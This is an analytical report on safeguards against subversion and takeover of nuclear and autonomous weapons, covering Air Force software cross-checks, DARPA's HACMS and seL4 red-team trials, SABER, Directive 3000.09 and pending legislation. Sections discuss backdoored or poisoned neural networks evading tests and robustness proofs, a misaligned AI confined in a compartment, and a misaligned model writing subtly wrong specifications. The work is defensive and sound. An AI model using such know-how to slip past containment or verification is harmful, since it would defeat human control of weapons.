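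Hayes is right about the omission, which is explicit in the instruction. His further claim, that inflated figures could make a president readier to use nuclear weapons, is speculation about how leaders read the numbers. It matters more for rogue software that both figures measure only the "always" side, meaning whether a weapon obeys a valid order. A weapon could score perfectly on every such test and still obey an invalid order. The instruction also has no measures for AI, although STRATCOM's leaders have since called for AI in the command system. The command may have revised the instruction after 2020.

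### Five checkers who are not independent

Anderson's example of the five checkers, each of whom misses one error in ten, bears directly on the cross-check analysis. Small departures from independence do a lot of damage:

| How the five checkers work | Chance that all five miss an error |
|---|---|
| Each works independently | 1 in 100,000 |
| The first misses 1 in 10, and each later one misses half of what reaches him | 1 in 160 |
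| Each misses 1 in 10 overall, but 1 error in 100 is invisible to all of them | about 1 in 100 |

Several checkers can miss the same error if the later ones assume that someone else has already looked and so check less carefully. They can also miss it if they all depend on the same faulty information, such as a list that contains a mistake. Adding more checkers doesn't help if none of them can see the error.

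In August 2007, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an aircraft carried live warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the schedule that the handlers were supposed to check the missiles against was out of date. One crew did not wait for an inspection to finish, another did not look through the small windows that show whether a warhead is real, and the control center did not check the serial numbers it received. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with their own informal checklist. After landing, the aircraft sat unguarded for nine hours.

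The Air Force's rules on independence can be read as an attempt to remove causes that could make the developer and the reviewers fail together. The two teams work for different employers, so one manager under pressure cannot hurry both. The tests are secret, so the developer cannot tailor the software to the review. The teams get their tools separately, which keeps a problem on the developer's computers from spreading to the reviewers'. Some shared causes remain. Both teams use the same compiler, so a defect in every copy would affect both. To address this, developers following the manual buy such tools in ways that keep the supplier from learning that they are for a nuclear weapon, which protects against a targeted attack but not an ordinary bug. Both teams also start from the same official requirements. If those leave out a hazard, the developer won't guard against it and the reviewers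 may not look for it.

A second team is still useful. Even if five checkers together miss 1 error in 100, they miss a tenth as many as one checker would. But multiplying their individual miss rates would overstate how much the extra checkers help.

### Why neural networks do not fit

The cross-check analysis assumes that a program's behavior is written down in a form a person can read, which isn't true of a neural network. The network is a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. The program that runs it can be short and easy to audit, because it mostly multiplies and adds. But whether the network classifies a vehicle as a bus or a missile launcher depends on millions or billions of weights that nobody chose individually. The manual's definition of software includes data files and external parameters, so the weights would presumably need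 certification along with the code.

A network could easily satisfy some of the rules. If nobody retrains it in service, it does not modify its own instructions. Engineers can make it give the same answer to the same input every time, and the weapon can check at startup that the weights are the approved ones.

The more thorough checks are much less effective on neural networks. Executing every statement helps find unused code in an ordinary program, but a simple network runs the same statements on every input, so a single test image could achieve full coverage and reveal nothing about a backdoor. Rebuilding the software from its source would mean retraining the network, which can be extremely expensive and often produces slightly different weights. The bit-for-bit comparison would then fail even if nobody had tampered with the software. If somebody had poisoned the training data, a successful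 rebuild would reproduce the effects.

Recertifying a neural network raises a similar problem. The Air Force decides how much regression testing to do by tracing which sections of the software have changed, but retraining can change nearly all of a network's weights. A developer who retrained a network to correct one mistake, such as confusing two kinds of truck, would in effect deliver a new program.

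Reviewers with access to a model's internal workings and training data may be able to find a hidden aim, as the teams with that access did in the experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. But finding one planted aim does not show that a model has no others, which is what "and nothing else" requires. The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons call for realistic trials, which can show how often a network is right under the conditions the testers thought of. The same 3/*n* arithmetic applies to these trials as to any other sample.

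Under the current manual, it is hard to see how an honest reviewer could approve a large neural network as nuclear critical software. The manual does leave room for one among the frequently updated programs that receive data from the critical software but cannot send anything back. It could not affect a critical signal there, but it could still influence what the crew and their commanders believe. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, warns that AI is already entering nuclear systems without the safety and security frameworks needed to manage it, and calls on every nuclear-armed country to conduct new reviews that account for AI.

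## DARPA's attempt to build a drone that resists hacking

The Air Force's cross-check of nuclear weapon software depends on human reviewers, who can miss errors in the code. Formal verification replaces some of that review with a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that software has a stated property on every possible input. For decades, such proofs were feasible only for programs too simple to be useful. In the 2010s, DARPA tried them on the software of real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program.

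### A quadcopter with no security

The program's aircraft team developed its methods on an open-source hobby quadcopter, then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself but has room for two pilots. Before anyone changed the software, DARPA gave a red team of professional hackers six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took control of the quadcopter from its operator in flight. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a 2018 article by developers of the program's core software, reports that the hackers could also have crashed the Little Bird or sent it anywhere they chose. Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack the helicopter, according to DARPA's case study *HACMS*.

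Fisher and her co-authors, who managed the program, were not surprised by the quadcopter's weakness. They thought the manufacturer had probably cared more about ensuring that somebody could always control the drone than about keeping strangers from controlling it, which amounts to favoring the "always" side of the always/never requirement.

The original software was a single block, so a hacker who broke into any part of it could reach the rest. The team rewrote about 80,000 of the software's 100,000 lines. Much of the new code was in a purpose-built language that rules out memory errors, which hackers often exploit and in which a program reads or writes outside the memory meant for it.

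The team then proved that the rebuilt drone has no memory errors. They also proved that it discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, which is a version of "never," and that any valid message that reaches it will eventually affect the motors. This last property is a weak version of "always," because jamming can keep a message from reaching the drone and "eventually" sets no deadline.

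After 16 months, the red team got another six weeks with the drone and all its code, but failed to break in by radio. A DARPA expert said the drone was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet." The rules excluded attacks on the hardware and anything that required touching the drone. The rebuilt version also had only about 80 percent of the original's satellite-guided route-following.

### A small core that keeps programs apart

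Few military aircraft could have most of their software rewritten, because they contain old code and suppliers' components that nobody wants to change. In the second phase, the team therefore deliberately added unproved software to the quadcopter, a camera application running on ordinary Linux, and set out to protect everything else from it.

The protection came from seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls every program's access to memory, devices and other programs, and a microkernel does only the minimum needed for this. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, which is small enough to prove correct. It runs each program in its own compartment and keeps a list of that compartment's permissions, called capabilities. Each capability identifies one object, such as a communication channel, and what the program may do with it. All requests go through the kernel,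 so a program without a capability for a channel can't send anything through it, even if a hacker has replaced every line of the program. This is the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

Each aircraft had a flight computer, which kept it stable and ran the motors, and a mission computer, which handled the radio, the camera and the route. On the quadcopter's mission computer, the camera software ran in its own compartment. A separate component held the cryptographic keys, checked that commands came from the ground station, and passed only genuine ones to the flight computer. No other component had a channel for sending commands to the flight computer, so every command had to go through this check. Hacked camera software could send messages to the checking component but could not read its keys or bypass it.

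Even a small system contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and permissions, and one mistaken entry could connect compartments that are meant to be separate. The developers wrote a tool that takes a diagram of the compartments and their permitted links, generates the settings, and produces a proof that the settings match the diagram.

Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter. They first moved the existing mission software, unchanged, into a single compartment. This added no security, but it allowed them to split the software into several compartments. They then rewrote the critical ones and left the camera software as it was. The program's managers compared this process to strengthening an old building against earthquakes.

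### What the proof guarantees and what it assumes

The main theorem about seL4 is functional correctness, which means that the kernel's code can do only what its specification allows. Further proofs show that a program can never gain more authority than the system's policy gives it, or read or change data without permission. For some processors, another proof extends these results from the source code to the machine instructions, so a compiler bug could not undermine them.

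These guarantees hold only if the processor behaves as its mathematical model does, and HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct. The proofs about secrecy do not cover information that leaks through the timing of a program's actions. The policy must also be right, because the kernel will permit a link from the camera to the flight computer if a designer includes one.

Fisher and colleagues give an example of the limits of a proof. A researcher named John Regehr used random tests and found 325 bugs in compilers, some of them in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were in a section that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. He tested the proved section for about six years of computer time and found none of the errors that he found in every other compiler.

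No proof covered the whole aircraft. The developers of seL4 acknowledge that they argued informally from their theorems to the security of the entire system. The helicopter's networking code had not been proved correct, although encryption limited what a hacker could do with it. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) overstates this evidence when it says that a proof of correct behavior "implies someone cannot hack it." Fisher and colleagues, by contrast, warned that the results hold only if the underlying assumptions are true.

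### Attacks from inside the aircraft

The second-phase trials were much harsher than the first. The red team had six weeks, the source code, and full administrator rights inside the camera's compartment, as if it had already broken in, and could run any program there. It failed to get out of the compartment, disturb the flight of either aircraft, or break in from outside. In one test, the hackers attacked from the camera compartment while the quadcopter was flying. They destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

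The final demonstration took place in February 2017, when the Little Bird flew itself around the hills near Mesa, Arizona. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked the mission computer. The attacks took over some subsystems but did not affect safe flight, and the safety pilot never touched the controls, though DARPA's account puts two test pilots on board. The helicopter also had a new geofence, a proved piece of software that overrides other programs to keep the aircraft inside a set area, and neither attack could push it out of that area.

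These trials tested subversion as well as capture, because the hostile code was on board from the start. They are also a reasonable approximation of having a misaligned AI in a compartment, since it could do no more than run whatever code it wanted there. A red team's failure is limited evidence about attackers with more skill or time, such as thousands of AI agents. The proof doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, so it should be more reliable against such attackers, but only if their attacks don't violate its assumptions.

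In 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention, and challenged attendees to hijack it. According to the seL4 project's website, nobody succeeded. DARPA says nobody has hacked the system since. But a few days at a convention add little to the evidence from the six-week trials, and a successful attacker might not have disclosed the hack.

### The slow spread to weapons

Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, credits the program's results with prompting a clause in a defense act that ordered the Pentagon to study its methods. DARPA went on to apply the tools to satellites and self-driving trucks. Yet eight years after the helicopter's flight, Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025), in *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA*, an article on the Army's website, described the successes as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services." They also cited a DARPA estimate that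 broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90 percent of the military's cyber vulnerabilities, but did not explain its basis.

The clearest case of a weapon program now using these methods is the MQ-9 Reaper, the armed drone whose ground computers caught a virus in 2011. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (June 2025) announced that the Air Force would apply formal tools to the Reaper's existing software in a project lasting about 24 months, which should end around mid-2027. The Air Force chose the Reaper partly because it presented fewer technical and cultural obstacles than other programs, so success would be encouraging but wouldn't show that a more difficult program could repeat it.

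DARPA is offering the military services faster software upgrades as well as better security. A typical software upgrade to an older weapon can require 12 to 18 months of testing, and the agency hopes to shorten this by catching errors while programmers are still writing the code. Army commanders accepted PALs on nuclear weapons once the locks let them do something they wanted, and faster upgrades may similarly persuade the services to accept DARPA's tools. The Army is considering formal methods for a whole line of equipment. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes plans for smaller 18-month projects in which a red team attacks a system before and after the tools are applied, as in HACMS. These projects would give the services figures on what the tools achieve and how much work they take.

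Work on the seL4 proofs also continues. Each proof applies to one processor family, so supporting a new family requires new proofs. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends and maintains the proofs, finished the proof of confidentiality for seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In June it had completed the first correctness proof for a version of seL4 designed to let critical and less critical real-time tasks share a computer. That proof covers RISC-V processors, and Proofcraft is adapting it for Arm under a DARPA program.

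### From 20 person-years to 123 libraries

Formal verification spread slowly mainly because it takes so much labor. The seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, then 20 verifying it, of which 11 went to the proof and nine to the tools the proof required. The proof ran to about 480,000 lines for a kernel of 10,000. Fisher and colleagues concluded in 2017 that developers should write a program and its proof together and avoid trying to verify existing code.

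AI has changed that calculation. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October with the company Theorem, reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries. The proofs apply to the compiled code, which is the form a computer runs. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

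The theorems about the libraries are much weaker than seL4's, so the number of libraries makes the comparison look more lopsided than it is. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer running Linux. Each proof shows that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failure of one of its built-in checks. A navigation library could meet these conditions and still return the wrong coordinates every time. The seL4 proof rules out an equivalent mistake because it compares everything the kernel does with a specification.

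Google DeepMind proved stronger properties the following month. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used teams of AI agents to prove that the existing, unmodified code behind the Signal messaging app has important security properties, including secrecy and authentication. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, too many for a person to check by reading, but a small, trusted program checks each step. People need to trust only about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model.

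With this arrangement, a military could verify weapons software using proofs written by an AI it did not trust, because a false proof would fail the check. A misaligned model could do more harm by writing a subtly wrong specification. In Google's system, an AI agent drafts the specifications under human guidance, so the quality of that guidance matters a great deal. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a blog post from a verification company, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

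### Where the proofs run out

The Little Bird's camera software helped it navigate. On a newer drone, the same compartment might hold a neural network that picks targets. seL4 could contain the network just as it contained the red team, so a backdoored or misaligned network could not rewrite the flight software or use a channel it had not been given. But an autonomous weapon has to act on the network's choice of target, so its designers must give the network a channel to send that choice. seL4's developers wrote that the worst a hacker in the camera compartment could do was "send incorrect data" to the software that managed the mission. That risk was tolerable for a helicopter following a route, and that software checked the data before using it. But incorrect data from a targeting network could identify a bus as a missile launcher, which is the harm the safeguard needs to prevent.

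Proofs can still help enforce a geofence in that case. The rule "stay inside this boundary" is easy to express in mathematics, and a monitor proved correct can enforce it without analyzing the network. The geofence works like the human-drawn map that limited the Swedish drone, and some proposals would require a similar check before weapons release. Inside the boundary, the choice of target still depends on the network.

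Some proofs apply to neural networks themselves. A common kind shows that a network gives the same answer for a particular image and for every image that differs from it by no more than a small number, ε, in any pixel. This rules out a class of subtle tampering with that image. It does not show that the answer is right, so a network that consistently mistook one particular bus for a launcher would pass. A backdoor could also survive, because a trigger such as a bright sticker changes a few pixels by far more than ε.

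The size of neural networks also makes them hard to verify. In many networks, each artificial neuron is either active or inactive for a given input, so 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Proof tools can handle huge numbers of combinations at once, and engineers have used them on networks of a few hundred neurons that advise drones on avoiding collisions. Networks that recognize vehicles are far larger. AI may well raise the size limit, as it has for ordinary software, but engineers would still have to specify what to prove. Nobody has defined a missile launcher in terms of pixels the way engineers can define a safe turn in terms of distances and speeds.

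### Testing battlefield AI by attacking it

When nobody can write a specification for a system, its developers have to rely more on testing. DARPA's SABER program (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is building a red team to attack military AI under realistic conditions. According to DARPA, researchers had already shown that they could poison training data, fool image recognition with physical patches and steal models, but mostly in simulations or controlled experiments. The agency concluded that the operational risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown." Nathaniel Bastian, the program's manager, told DARPA's news service that nobody had fully explored how an enemy might combine such attacks to do real harm on the battlefield.

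The program documents describe a team that will use physical objects, hacking, electronic warfare and attacks on the AI models. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, it will examine air and ground systems that could enter service within one to three years. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that the program will have four stages and last about two years.

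SABER's results will be harder to interpret than those of HACMS. On the Little Bird, the red team tested whether the assumptions behind a proof held in practice. If SABER's red team fails to fool a target-recognition model, no theorem about the model's judgment will support the conclusion that it is secure. A successful attack would be much more informative because it would identify a weakness that someone could try to fix.

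DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists two test vehicles: a self-driving ground vehicle with cameras and laser ranging, and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The attacking team has to consider several sensors at once, because deceiving one may not deceive the whole vehicle. DARPA also plans to vary how much the attackers know about each system. The HACMS red team had all the source code from the start, so its trials could not show how much that knowledge helps an attacker.

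## American rules for autonomous weapons: Directive 3000.09 and the 2027 defense bill

DARPA can develop and demonstrate safeguards, but it cannot order the armed services to use them. The main American rules for weapons that pick their own targets are in a short Department of Defense policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch judged in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) that the directive revised the original 2012 policy without radically changing it.

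A directive is department policy, not law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite within 90 days, by early September. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the best guide to the current rules.

### Human judgment and the limits of an attack

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not define the appropriate level or require a person to approve each attack, so all the human judgment may come before launch. A Pentagon statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites the directive to claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop." This is misleading because the directive includes a process for approving weapons that have no operator in the loop.

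Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt for air-defense radars in one valley for half an hour. Under the directive, testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the drone will finish its attack within that time and area, and within any other limits the commander intended. If the drone can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing." This is the directive's most useful rule against takeover because it specifies what the weapon itself must do.

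The rule does not specify which part of the weapon enforces the limits. If the targeting software also enforces the limits on area and time, anyone who subverts that software can bypass them. The geofence on DARPA's helicopter, by contrast, was a separate program that could override the others. A drone with either design could satisfy the directive if it passed its tests.

Limits on time and area also do not protect an ambulance in the valley. To protect it, the directive relies on the weapon's targeting logic and the plan for using it, which together must account for "risks to non-targets."

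### Tampering and unauthorized parties

The directive addresses takeover most directly by requiring "anti-tamper mechanisms" and cybersecurity appropriate to the harm that could follow from "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system." It leaves the details to other Pentagon documents on cybersecurity and system safety. It also calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain, which is hard to achieve with a neural network.

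The directive's broad definition of "failure" lists causes including coding errors, jamming, false signals, decoys, enemy cyberattacks and "infiltration into the industrial supply chain," so it covers both capture and subversion by a supplier. It doesn't mention disloyal insiders or misaligned AI. A model pursuing its own aim is not obviously an "unauthorized party," particularly if the Pentagon deliberately installed it. Two other passages come closer to covering misaligned AI. Testers must analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior," and the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that shows unintended behavior. That ability helps only if someone notices the behavior in time and the weapon still receives and carries out the command.

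Nuclear practice separates accidents from deliberate misuse because they require different evidence. The directive puts both under "failure" and calls for programs to reduce the resulting unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives." It adds that this doesn't mean minimizing the risk "by never engaging targets." This is the same always/never tradeoff as in nuclear weapons, but the directive sets no numerical limit like the nuclear one of one in a billion.

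The directive makes one senior official responsible for overseeing "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For the AI, it asks officials to work out testable requirements for putting the ethical principles into practice. It is much harder to design a test for whether a model is "governable" than for whether a radio rejects unsigned messages.

### Senior review and its exceptions

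An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

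The first review mainly covers the weapon's design and test plans. At the second, reviewers must verify that protections against tampering and hacking are in place, that the tests covered possible enemy action, and that someone will monitor the weapon for changes that could cause it to fail.

Some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt from the senior review, provided they target equipment and not people. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt. Both groups must still meet the rules on design and testing. Patriot batteries were doing a similar defensive job in 2003 when they shot down two friendly aircraft.

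The largest exemption from senior review is for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. A drone sent against a particular column of tanks is semi-autonomous, but one sent against any tank of a certain model is not. The distinction depends on what the weapon is "intended" to do, so a drone whose software could choose targets by itself is exempt if the Pentagon intends an operator to choose them. Intent is a reasonable way to sort weapons for most purposes but a poor one for takeover, which consists of making a weapon do something its owners didn't intend. Sorting by capability would catch more of the risk, though it might add a great many guided missiles to the workload of the three busy senior officials who review these weapons.

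An approved weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Outsiders can't tell whether senior review has ever stopped a weapon. According to Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through the process as of 2019. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process "with regard to any particular weapon system." It is sensible to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, but disclosing how many weapons officials had reviewed and rejected seems unlikely to help an enemy.

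### Testing with hostile inputs

The directive requires every weapon it covers to be tested realistically against "adaptive adversaries," including repeated cybersecurity tests. Any changes after the first operational tests require checks that "critical safety features have not been degraded."

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, issued in December 2024 by the Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, turns this into procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It adds testing with hostile inputs, which are data that an enemy has arranged to deceive the system, such as a painted pattern that makes a truck look like something else. It also adds testing in degraded conditions, such as when a sensor is damaged or jamming has cut the radio link. These tests matter for takeover because a weapon that stays in its valley with good satellite navigation may leave it when given false navigation signals.

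These tests cover only a sample of conditions, so a system that passes 60 jamming trials in a row could still have a failure rate of about 5 percent, and the results don't show how it would handle kinds of jamming that nobody tried. CNAS (2025), a defense think tank, also warned that technical measures of one module may not correlate with how the whole system performs in operations. For example, a target recognizer might score 98 percent on a set of photographs and still be useless on a smoky road.

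Before a weapon enters service, tests must also show that the military can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior, such as a model confusing buses with launchers. The weapon therefore has to accept new software quickly, so its security depends heavily on who can approve an update and how the weapon recognizes an approved one. The Air Force took the opposite approach with its most critical nuclear software, where every change reopens certification.

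The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Orders to move faster

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy meant to make the military an "AI-first" force. It set a goal of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, which include those in Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101.

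Thirty days is a short time to check a model for hidden behavior, especially for a customer who can't see its training data. The thirty-day goal is less worrying for a model that summarizes documents than for one that selects targets, and weapons will usually run something smaller and older than the latest chatbot. But a model first deployed for office work can later be used to advise someone with a weapon.

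The president ordered the rewrite of the directive on June 5, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum calls for removing barriers to rapid deployment but also for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." The directive is to be reviewed annually, partly to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command.

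The memorandum also calls for contracts that prevent vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. This removes one form of outside control, since a company that can switch off a weapon's software has some power over the weapon, and so does anyone who breaks into the company. But a vendor that discovers a dangerous fault may have to wait for permission before withdrawing the model. The memorandum followed a related dispute in February and March, when the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

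Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, asking what the Pentagon would do to protect American troops and allies if the new directive sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he was also worried about the haste of the rewrite.

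Others saw the rewrite as a chance to improve the directive's definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening them, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised." CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes widening them to count the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The 2023 directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems," so a program that only recommends targets to a commander can fall outside it. CSIS's proposal is the better one for guarding against takeover, because software that misleads a commander can cause an attack without access to the weapon.

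### The Senate committee's text

The January waiver board could not waive rules set by statute. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee, which drafts the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, included rules for autonomous weapons in its fiscal 2027 draft. According to the Arms Control Association, the text largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The text also borrows from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) describe Kelly's aim as keeping humans in authority over lethal force.

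The draft keeps the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment and tries to give it some content. A weapon would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise it
- include a way to intervene or terminate its operation
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

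The directive already describes some weapons as operator-supervised, meaning that an operator can stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur," but it doesn't require this of every autonomous weapon. The committee's text would go further. It is unclear how strictly it would bind a drone that has lost its radio link, because nobody can supervise such a drone or take manual control of it. If the drone must then stop attacking, the rule is a strong safeguard, but an enemy could exploit it by jamming the link. If supervision before launch is enough, the rule adds little to the directive.

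Records of target selection would help investigators discover that someone had subverted a weapon, as long as the weapon's own software couldn't alter them. It is fairly easy to store the image a neural network received, the label it chose and its confidence score. Recording its "logic" is much harder, because nobody can yet work out from a network's millions of weights why it made a particular choice.

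The committee also wants a central repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This may be the most useful of the new provisions. GAO's reviews of weapon tests found operators who ignored an intrusion because their system crashed so often. A crew can't tell that another crew has had a similar problem, but someone reading reports from both might. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the bill has sections on AI incident reporting and on updating the autonomy policy.

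Other parts of the draft would write the existing review process into law, make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, and bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee nevertheless urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reports that the committee also directs the department to prepare for AI agents "at scale and speed."

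The new drone command is a possible weak point. A committee staffer told Breaking Defense that it would get "some test and evaluation authorities, and limited acquisition authorities." An organization that buys drones, tests them and is under orders to field them quickly is poorly placed to find reasons for delay. Much would depend on whether DOT&E had enough staff to check the command's work.

The Senate committee approved its bill 18 to 9, and its House counterpart approved a different one 44 to 12, according to MeriTalk. Each chamber then had to pass its own version before the two could negotiate a compromise to send to the president. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that still called for talks with Congress by December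 31 about the new command's powers. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. The command is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027, whether or not the safeguards have become law.

LawAI points to two relevant requirements in the fiscal 2026 defense act, which Congress enacted the year before. One is a committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks, and the other is a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses.

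### GAO's ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, provides some of the little public evidence on how well programs follow existing rules. It covers the Pentagon's Responsible AI guidance, which weapons programs must follow under Directive 3000.09. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including tools for recognizing targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

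NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidance. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Six had identified risks in using their system in the field. This last figure may be the most reassuring of the three, since it means that six teams had looked for risks and found some. The other four may have had harmless projects, or they may not have looked carefully enough.

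GAO examined only ten cases, while the Pentagon reported 378 AI projects in February 2026 and officials thought the true number was higher. GAO cautioned that its sample can't show how common these problems are. Even if the sample had been random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent. Some of the projects were at an early stage. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) points out that the survey ran from June to August 2025. It therefore measured practice before the January strategy required everyone to speed up.

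The findings about the oversight bodies don't depend on the sample. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible for Responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the rest. A council meant to settle problems across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. GAO recommended that the department define the council's job and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by late October.

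### Delay as a military risk

In a January speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth argued that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment." The argument is serious, because delaying a weapon is not necessarily safe. Battlefield technology changes very quickly, which *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) treats as familiar from Ukraine. A drone that spends three years in review may be useless when it arrives, and the troops waiting for it will fight with older equipment that is often easy to hack too. Fast procedures can also deliver repairs sooner.

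Critics reply that evaluation has not kept up with what the Pentagon wants to deploy, and that mistakes will harm soldiers and civilians. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his Ranger platoon's 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan to argue for keeping human judgment in such decisions. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

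The argument for speed is weakest on takeover. A weapon that an enemy or its own software can turn against its owners is worse than no weapon, so imperfect alignment can do more harm than the modest loss of performance the argument assumes, such as a missile missing a bit more often. Cheap drones built in large numbers will probably share software, so one planted flaw could be in thousands of them at once, and an enemy who knew of it could wait to use it until it mattered most. Some of the remedies would also be quick. Holding regular council meetings, or finding out who will monitor a system after deployment, would not have delayed any of GAO's ten projects by years.

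### Mechanisms and aims

Nuclear rules differ from these mainly in how often they name the thing that must stop an unauthorized act:

| Safeguard | Rules for autonomous weapons | Nuclear practice |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision | An aim: "appropriate levels" of judgment | Two distinct human actions before the final launch or release signal |
| Limits on an attack | A required response: stop or ask the operator | Critical software stops all critical signals after a fault it can't recover from |
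| Tampering | A type of mechanism, with its strength left open | A code lock that disables the weapon after too many wrong entries |
| Changed software | New senior review if the algorithms "substantially differ" | Any change to critical software reopens certification |
| Scrutiny before use | Approval by named officials, with exemptions | Independent reviewers read the code, run secret tests and rebuild the program |
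| Stopping the weapon | An ability to deactivate it, with clear procedures for operators; the Senate text adds fail-safe manual control | One human action is enough to cancel |
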